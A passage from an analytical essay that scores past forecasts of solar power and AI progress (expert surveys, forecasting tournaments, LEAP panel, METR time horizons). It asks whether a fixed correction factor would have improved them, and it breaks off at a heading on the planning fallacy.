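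Small units may make a technology's growth more variable as well as faster. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* says that the growth of such technologies varies more between countries and is particularly hard to project. Solar's fall in 2026 fits that, since the panels were as easy to mass-produce as ever and the change came from the rules for selling power. The unit-size explanation is a reasonable ground for putting a new technology in one reference class or the other, but it doesn't yet provide a tested number for either class.

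### Are energy scenarios forecasts?

The IEA's defence is that most of these projections were not forecasts. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* explains that there is "no single storyline about the future of energy", so the Outlook presents several scenarios, none of them a forecast. A scenario describes what would follow from certain policies. If governments then adopt stronger policies, solar capacity above the scenario's level doesn't prove that the analysts were wrong.

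Some of the errors can fairly be defended on the grounds that an analyst asked to hold policy fixed should leave out future measures. Germany's subsidies and China's industrial policy did a lot to make solar cheap. Policy changes can also make forecasts too high. In 2025 the IEA cut its American forecast largely because the government ended tax credits early. Resources for the Future also expects, in its *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), that sustaining the recent growth of wind and solar will require continued policy support.

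The defence doesn't work for the cost projections. None of the 2,905 had costs falling by even 6% a year, although some assumed very strong climate policies. The modellers were wrong about the technology under every policy they tried. The IEA also makes its own judgements when it holds policy fixed. In the 2025 Outlook's Current Policies Scenario, which counts only measures already in place, yearly solar installations stall at about the 2024 level. According to pv magazine, this is largely because the IEA expects solar to become harder to fit into power systems. The IEA also publishes what it calls forecasts in its separate yearly reports on renewables.

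For a planner who needs a date, the accuracy of past projections matters more than whether they were called scenarios or forecasts. You can correct a scenario like any other raw forecast, but the correction then covers both the analysts' errors about technology and the difference between the policies they assumed and those governments later adopt. That policy difference can change with each election.

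It also changes with the choice of scenario. According to Carbon Brief, the IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario in 2025 after pressure from the Trump administration. Solar installations average 540 GW a year to 2035 in that scenario and up to 650 GW in the Outlook's other projections, so the choice of scenario alone can change the forecast by about a fifth. The 2025 edition also dropped the 2030 figures for renewables that earlier editions included. The old main scenario has no obvious successor, so it is unclear where to apply a correction factor estimated from it. The 2026 Outlook also starts from what IEA's *The future of solar power* calls the biggest supply shock in the history of the energy system.

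## Surveys of AI researchers scored against events

AI researchers have predicted dates for the same list of tasks in several surveys. Levermore (2023) used this list to test a fixed correction in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He scored the forecasts for 32 tasks, then moved every date later or earlier by the same factor and scored them again. The unadjusted forecasts scored best, but 23 of the 32 median dates were still in the future when he wrote in early 2023, compared with only four by mid-2026.

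### Levermore's test

The forecasts come from a survey that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran with colleagues in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The tasks ranged from folding laundry to proving new theorems, and at least 24 people gave dates for each. A task counted as feasible once a well-funded lab could do it within a year if it chose to.

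AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists median answers of a 10% chance within two years, 50% within seven and 90% within fifteen for AI writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades. Levermore judged which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. He subtracted a year from the time since the survey to allow for the definition of "feasible", so he needed the researchers' probabilities at 5.5 years.

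Levermore got these probabilities by rounding down to the last one whose date had passed. The essay task, for example, counts as a 10% forecast, although a straight line between the two- and seven-year answers gives 38%. On this basis, the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible, and Levermore judged that ten were. The first row below gives his Brier scores (lower is better). The other two rows are new calculations from his table of dates and verdicts.

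| Method | Dates 1.5 times later | Raw forecasts | Dates 1.5 times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's published scores | 0.26 or 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| His rounding rule, as he states it | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Straight lines between the stated dates | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The raw forecasts score better every time, but by much less than the published scores suggest. His figure of 0.27 for later dates can be reproduced only if tasks that haven't reached their 10% date get a probability of zero, but he wrote in his notes that he rounded them up to 10%. His 0.29 for sooner dates is harder to explain, since dividing the dates by 1.5 gives 0.25 and even halving them gives only 0.28. When probabilities are interpolated linearly instead of rounded, the raw forecasts beat the later ones by 0.01 to 0.02. With 32 tasks, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.03.

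The scores also depend on a few close calls. Levermore's first version gave the raw forecasts 0.19. Two days later he changed two verdicts after readers objected. He had counted beating the best StarCraft players as done, but DeepMind's system had beaten 99.8% of players and not the champions. He had also counted explaining a computer's moves in a game as not done. The two changes raised the score to 0.21. (The 0.26 for later dates, which still stands in his summary, seems to be left over from the first version.)

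Readers of the same post on another site also disputed whether the essay was feasible. Levermore had found no public case of an essay written wholly by ChatGPT getting high marks, and a teacher he asked gave one a 5 out of 9. He thought GPT-4, released two weeks after his post, was probably good enough. If the essay counts as feasible, his rounding rule gives 0.24 for the raw forecasts and leaves the sooner ones at 0.25, so changing that one judgment removes most of the difference between them.

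The raw forecasts scored 0.21, no better than giving every task a 31% chance, the share Levermore judged feasible. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks at random, the score was worse, at 0.31, though that was an unlucky shuffle, since the average over all possible shuffles is 0.27.

A task can also be feasible without anyone having done it. The researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds within six years. Levermore counted this as a miss, but no leading lab seems to have tried very hard. He accepts that looking only at public achievements probably makes his count of tasks achieved too low.

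### Scoring the tasks again in December 2026

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the same 2016 forecasts in 2023 and also found no bias, with six tasks coming sooner than the median date and six later. But that record was censored, because fifteen tasks had a median of exactly ten years. Any of these that AI had done by 2023 counted as sooner than forecast, and the rest weren't counted. All fifteen dates have now passed.

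The score below is a new calculation, not a published one. It uses the probabilities respondents gave for mid-2026, ten years after the survey. Anything AI had done by December 2026 was feasible by mid-2026 under the survey's definition, since a lab could have done it within a year. Deciding what to count is difficult, so it helps to try three counts.

The lowest count, 12, adds one task to the 11 that Alexander counted as done in 2023 (Levermore's ten plus the essay). The added task is matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. AI has gone much further since the Olympiad gold medals of 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*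 (2026). The Putnam is well within reach of such models.

A middle count of 16 adds four tasks that both judges had marked as not done: translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, handling telephone banking, recognising an object after seeing one picture of it, and reading aloud as well as a voice actor. These additions are judgements based on the general standard of AI in late 2026, not on tests designed for each task. Reading aloud is the least certain, because an expert listener must be unable to tell the AI from the actor.

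The highest count, 23, includes seven more tasks that are open to dispute:

- Outperforming professional testers on all Atari games. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted this as done in 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark. Levermore and Alexander didn't. *Atari early* argues that it was probably feasible even if "all" means every game for the Atari 2600 console.
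- Proving theorems fit for top journals. AI can now do this, but the task also asks for it to be routine and autonomous, with the AI choosing what to prove.
- Composing a song good enough for the US Top 40, and one that experienced listeners can't tell from a new Taylor Swift song. A chart position depends on more than the music, which makes the first of these hard to judge.
- Translating a newly discovered language from one parallel text, learning to translate speech from subtitled films, and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. A lab that tried could plausibly do all three.

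The remaining nine tasks are a bestselling novel, five games and three jobs for robots. All three counts use the 2023 verdicts for these. If AI has done any of them since, the case for earlier dates is at least as strong as the table shows.

Half the researchers gave the year by which a task would reach a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability for a stated year. The table shows scores for both sets of answers, with linear interpolation between answers where needed.

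| Tasks counted as feasible | Researchers gave | Dates 1.5 times later | Raw forecasts | Dates 1.5 times sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | years | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 12 | probabilities | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 16 | years | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 16 | probabilities | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 23 | years | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 23 | probabilities | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

A "sooner" correction clearly does best only if most of the disputed tasks count as feasible. On the lowest count, a "later" correction does best. On the middle count, which seems the most defensible, moving the dates sooner improves the half of the researchers' forecasts that the survey asked for in one way and worsens the half it asked for in the other. Levermore's result hasn't been overturned, but it no longer gives much support to leaving the forecasts uncorrected.

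The totals also hide large errors in opposite directions. This table uses the middle count.

| Kind of task | Number | Expected by mid-2026, from years | Expected by mid-2026, from probabilities | Counted as feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, speech, images and code | 14 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 14 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Games and robots | 10 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1 |
| Songs, novels, unknown languages and physical laws | 6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

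The forecasts were too late for language and code and too early for games and robots. The biggest misses were in mathematics. The median forecast for the Putnam was 35 years, so the waiting-time ratio is at most 0.3, and dividing that wait by 1.5 would only have moved the date from 2051 to about 2040. The median for proving publishable theorems was 50 years. If that task counts as feasible, its ratio is at most 0.21. The median for Angry Birds was four years, and if AI still can't win, the ratio is already 2.6.

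Separate corrections for each field would have worked far better than a single one, but that is easy to say in hindsight. Levermore did notice the same split in 2023, when he wrote that AI was ahead of the forecasts in text and coding and behind in games and robotics. The tasks added to the count since then fit his description, which is mild evidence that the split lasts, though the fit partly reflects the decision to carry over the old verdicts for games and robots.

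Even a well-measured correction for these tasks might not apply to forecasts of human-level AI. In a later survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between respondents' dates for the tasks and their dates for machines matching humans at nearly everything.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Asking researchers for a year generally gives earlier dates than asking them for a probability. In 2016, researchers who were asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence said 40 years. The survey defined this as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other researchers, asked for the chance that it would happen within 40 years, said 30%, when a consistent answer would have been about 50%.

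Researchers give much shorter timelines when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Those asked for years gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied the same chance within 34 years. The second figure is twice the first, a larger difference than the correction Levermore tested. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, asking for a year made timelines 57% shorter.

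The pattern is less regular for individual tasks. Levermore checked ten and found that asking for a probability instead of a year gave a later date for five, the same date for three and an earlier date for two. The question format still makes a considerable difference over the whole list. Researchers who gave years expected about 18 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by mid-2026, while those who gave probabilities expected about 13. The middle count of 16 is between the two.

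Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues average the answers to both, which changes the raw forecast. In the averaged answers from 2016, researchers expected AI to do 20 of the tasks within ten years. When only the answers given in years are counted, 28 tasks have medians of ten years or less.

A different change of wording has an even bigger effect. In 2023 the combined forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task, but 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, which respondents considered after a series of questions about particular jobs. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. Respondents may have assumed that automating jobs requires employers to adopt the machines, or thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious.

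The method of combining answers also matters. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data by pooling the questions about tasks and occupations and taking medians instead of means. This moved the date for even odds from 2047 to 2073. Halving the wait from 2023 turns 2073 into 2048, one year after the uncorrected published date, but turns 2047 into 2035. The same correction applied to the same answers can therefore give dates 13 years apart, so a rule for survey forecasts has to specify the question, the wording and the method of averaging.

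### How the dates moved between surveys

| Survey | Even odds of machines matching or beating humans at all or nearly all tasks |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The 2019 survey used a slightly easier definition, more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people from 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change could be due to chance. Over the same period, researchers' forecasts for 13 of 18 tasks moved earlier, by 29 years for the Putnam math competition and 25 for writing a bestselling novel.

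Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. This shortened the expected wait from 37 years to 24, roughly equivalent to dividing it by 1.5. Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks on both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year.

The 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys shows that researchers changed their minds, probably because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. People sometimes cite it as proof that AI forecasts are too late, but it doesn't measure an error, because the event hasn't happened yet. If high-level machine intelligence arrives in 2070, the 2022 forecast will have been closer than the 2023 one. And if the 2022 forecast was too late, the 2023 researchers have already corrected some of the error.

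Extrapolating the change would also have failed before. Survey forecasts had barely moved in the six years to 2022, so someone extrapolating then would have wrongly expected no movement the next year. Newer results are hard to add to the series. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says the group ran another survey in 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 from an expert panel in spring 2026, but that panel was forecasting when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

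Forecast errors can be measured for tasks that AI has since completed. Alexander found that the 2022 survey did far worse than the 2016 survey. AI had completed nine tasks earlier than the 2022 survey's median dates and none later. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and, according to Alexander's judges, could do five of the tasks, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Some of the other tasks had been done before the survey began. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median forecast for this in 2022 was 2027.

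The score of nine to none is less one-sided than it looks because Alexander graded the 2022 survey in 2023. Its earliest median date was 2024, so no forecast could yet have turned out too early. Six of the median dates had passed by December 2026. AI had done four of those six tasks by 2023. The other two were StarCraft and Angry Birds, which the surveyed researchers expected by 2025 and 2024. If neither is feasible yet, four of the six forecasts were too late and two were too early.

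The 2023 survey's forecast for the hardest mathematics task was much too late. Researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came three years after the survey, so the ratio of actual to forecast time was about 0.1.

### Predictions that stay the same distance away

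Alexander suspects that many researchers give whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a problem that hard. According to Platt's law, an old joke, human-level AI is always 30 years away. If researchers had reasoned this way about the tasks, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, and if they had stood by their forecasts, no date would have moved. The date for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two.

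Older predictions show a similar pattern. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and predictions whose dates had not yet passed resembled those that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict that a technology they long for will arrive just before they die. If this were true, a correction would have to depend on the forecaster's age. They compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no sign of this pattern.

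A habit of forecasting "about 20 years" is a bigger problem for a fixed correction, because the size of the error depends on the forecast's date. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2036. A 20-year forecast from 1976 would then need to be multiplied by 3, one from 2006 by 1.5, and one from 2026 by 0.5. A correction based on the first two would roughly double the 2026 forecast, which should be halved.

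## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI progress

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers give each question a deadline and a rule for settling it, and the forecasters know they will be scored. This removes much of the vagueness that made the surveys and old documents hard to grade. Four records of this kind cover AI since 2021. Their forecasters underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it, especially in mathematics, but many of their one-year forecasts were close.

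### Two tournaments from 2021 and 2022

The oldest record is from Steinhardt's contest. In its first year, AI's odds of solving a MATH problem were about seven times as high as the forecasters had expected. Steinhardt's next forecast was slightly too high, so multiplying its odds by seven would have made it badly wrong.

The second record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, starting just as that MATH result came out. The 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and climate, as well as superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

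| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the probability the group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, an unbiased group's figures should average about 50% over many questions. If the four results were independent, an unbiased group would average 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about 0.1% of the time. But the same wave of progress in language models produced all four results. If they count as a single surprise, an unbiased group would do at least as badly as the experts about 25% of the time, and at least as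 badly as the superforecasters about 10% of the time.

The tournament's forecasts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million.

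This is better evidence against a general rule than a comparison of separate surveys would be, because the superforecasters answered both sets of questions in the same months, with the same incentives. If they generally underrated technology, their hydrogen forecasts should have shown it as well as their AI forecasts. A rule of expecting everything sooner would have improved their AI forecasts and worsened the other two. On these questions, it would have helped to expect faster progress in AI alone, and also to expect slower progress in climate technology.

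The experts expected more progress in both fields than the superforecasters did. That made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and air capture, so their better AI results may partly reflect a general expectation of progress. On questions within the experts' own fields, the two groups were almost equally accurate overall.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical forecaster in either group did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The group medians were much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, someone planning to correct an individual's forecast should first check whether the trend alone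 would do better.

The tournament also includes questions that won't have answers until 2030, and these are an unusually good use for a correction. The same people answered them in 2022, with the same information they used for the questions that have since been resolved. Superforecasters, for example, gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Whatever these forecasters failed to foresee about AI affects those answers too, so there is a good case for raising them. Their 2030 forecasts for hydrogen and air capture probably need correcting the other way.

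### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, an online publication, asked its readers to forecast AI's progress over the next year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They probably expected faster progress than almost any other group would.

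The last column of the table shows the actual gain during the year divided by the gain the median forecaster expected. A figure above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
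| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The geometric mean for the five benchmarks is 1.08, so AI improved about 8% more than forecast. This bias is much smaller than the differences between benchmarks. Forecasts for Cybench were too low partly because forecasters thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test. Forecasts for SWE-bench were too high partly because forecasters expected scores to quickly reach the practical maximum of around 90%.

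While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The announcement changed the direction of the forecast error, from a median around 30% below the eventual result to one around 10% above it. An upward correction estimated from the earlier forecasts would therefore have made the later ones less accurate.

About half of the revenue error, measured in logs, came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the December total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given nearly $22 billion from the December figure. Forecasters also underestimated how fast sales would grow, which accounts for the other half of the error.

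The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Forecasters put the chance at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The 30% forecast looks like an underestimate, but one event with that probability happening is weak evidence of bias, and OpenAI decides the ratings itself.

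Some participants gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. The benchmark ranges were therefore about the right width, and a rule that shifted them all upwards would have made some of them miss the result.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on its short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. These results give little reason to trust one group's long-term timelines over another's, which weakens the argument that a run of one-year surprises shows how to correct a thirty-year forecast.

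The AI Digest has run a new survey for 2026, whose forecasts can be scored after the year ends.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which a fixed group of people make new forecasts every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

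In August and September 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and one had been solved by then. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports expert medians of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Linear interpolation between the 2030 and 2040 medians gives a 50% chance by about 2038.

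The first solution came a year after the survey. The experts' probabilities imply about a 4% chance of a solution by then. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the proof, which OpenAI had checked in Lean. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

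Other forecasters did no better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind, which is later than the 2023 survey's date. The forecasting site Metaculus had its own medians in about November 2025.

| Forecast | Median date | Actual date | Waiting-time ratio |
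|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: AI solves a problem of this kind | about 2054 | September 2026 | 0.06 |
| LEAP experts: AI solves or helps to solve one | about 2038 | September 2026 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus: anyone solves the next one | September 2031 | September 2026 | 0.14 |
| Metaculus: anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis | December 2059 | November 2026 | 0.03 |

Halving these waits would have reduced the error every time, but most of it would have remained. The LEAP date would have moved from 2038 to early 2032. Even a panellist who gave a 50% chance by 2030, enough to rank in the most confident quarter, had a ratio of about 0.2.

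The four ratios come from only two events, and the last row benefits from hindsight, since Metaculus users gave dates for all six open problems, including 2072 for P versus NP, which is still unsolved. Some LEAP panellists also gave low probabilities because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. A correction based on their answers would therefore partly reflect the delay in awarding the prize, not just the speed of AI progress.

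Still, some of the reasoning was wrong. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad a month before the survey opened, and LEAP says that panellists with high forecasts often cited this. Those with low forecasts tended to reply that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem needs new concepts. Several thought that AI would need an entirely new design before it could solve one.

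The panel's forecasts were also too low on two other tests. Its median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and Todd says AI had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, the median expert in late 2025 forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

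Todd, who is on the panel, concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. But he was writing in October 2026, before most of the deadlines. An event forecast for 2030 could already have happened by then, which would show that the forecast was too late, but no forecast for 2030 could yet be shown to be too early. Superforecasters predicted $90 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026, which already counts as a miss because the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Murphy and colleagues' experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, and that forecast can't be shown to be too high for years. Most forecasters had expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd says they were right.

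He also finds that the leaders of AI companies predicted advances slightly too early. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. Someone using both sets of forecasts would therefore need to shorten the panel's timelines and lengthen the company leaders' timelines.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

LEAP's best-defined forecasts concern a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives a model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. Both horizons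 measure task length by the time a skilled person takes, not the time the AI spends working.

In January 2026, METR calculated three doubling times for the 50% horizon, each from a different starting year. The 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend, so we can use the same doubling times to infer what LEAP's panellists were assuming.

LEAP opened a survey on 20 April 2026 that asked what the best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

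| Trend extended from 1.5 hours | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.7 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 hours |

The experts' forecast was slightly below the slowest trend. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In less than three weeks, the published record had risen most of the way to the level the experts expected by December.

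METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months, shorter than in the trend since 2023 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, the 80% horizon would have taken only about two more weeks to pass 3.4 hours.

Halving a timeline is clearly justified in this case. If a forecaster assumes a doubling every seven months and the true doubling time is 3.6 months, every threshold, near or distant, arrives in 3.6/7, or about 51%, of the forecast time. But the correction is right only for a forecaster who still assumes the seven-month doubling.

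The answers from LEAP's experts imply that progress would slow sharply after 2026 rather than follow the old trend. The experts assumed a doubling time of about seven months for 2026, but their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes only about 1.2 doublings, or one every two and a half to three years. At the November pace, models would have reached eight hours in about October 2026. Halving the wait to 2030 would give 2028, which still looks too late, while the year-end forecast implies a smaller error in pace. One factor therefore can't correct both answers, even though they came from the same people and concern the same measure.

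The measure being forecast has also changed. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more. This raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times; the rest were estimated. By May, METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

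The November results use a new set of much longer tasks. Public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers. That figure can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts, which were for 80% success on the earlier tasks. But it is close to Cotra's January median of 24 hours and far below the 100 hours she moved to in March, both described in Planned Obsolescence. Her first forecast now looks much better than her correction, though the new tasks may give lower horizons than the old ones would have.

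Uncertainty about the length of METR's time horizons can be as large as the corrections people propose. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts of how fast horizons grow are therefore easier to score fairly than forecasts of their length in hours.

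A high benchmark score may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He compares different kinds of task, so this doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But a forecaster could predict a benchmark result too late and still predict too early when AI will do the job.

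### Few independent surprises

These records look stronger than they are if each question is counted separately, because many of the questions overlap. MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all test mathematics, and progress on the coding benchmarks shares much of the same cause. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, has driven progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

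All the questions also come from a single boom in AI spending, between 2021 and 2026, so a correction estimated from them includes the effect of that boom. If investment fell, the correction could remain in use after its cause had gone, as a correction for solar installations would have in 2026.

The choice of questions matters too. Organisers pick questions whose answers are in doubt, and researchers design benchmarks that current models fail. Scores on a new benchmark therefore have plenty of room to rise, and the benchmark gives AI companies a target. Forecasts about such benchmarks may need a correction that would be wrong for outcomes nobody is trying to maximise, such as public concern about AI.

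A correction limited to tasks with checkable answers fits the record better than one applied to all of AI. In METR's November tests, models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But this distinction, like the one between small energy units and large plants, became popular after most of the results were known.

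The strongest evidence for a lasting bias is that new groups of forecasters repeated a mistake that earlier groups had made publicly. The Persuasion Tournament's forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark although Steinhardt's forecasters had just done so, and LEAP's experts underestimated AI progress in research mathematics just after the Olympiad results had surprised forecasters. Forecasters also seem slow to change their long-range views. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered LEAP's question about AI's importance in 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average started lower and moved about twice as far. Both groups gave those answers before AI solved its first Millennium problem, so the record can't yet show how much of the bias in mathematics remains.

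## Experiments on time estimates and their correction

Technology forecasts can take decades to score, but researchers can check people's estimates of how long their own work will take within weeks. They can then change how people make the estimates and see whether the errors shrink. In the best-known experiments, changes that reduced or removed the bias left the average size of the errors about the same.

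### The planning fallacy

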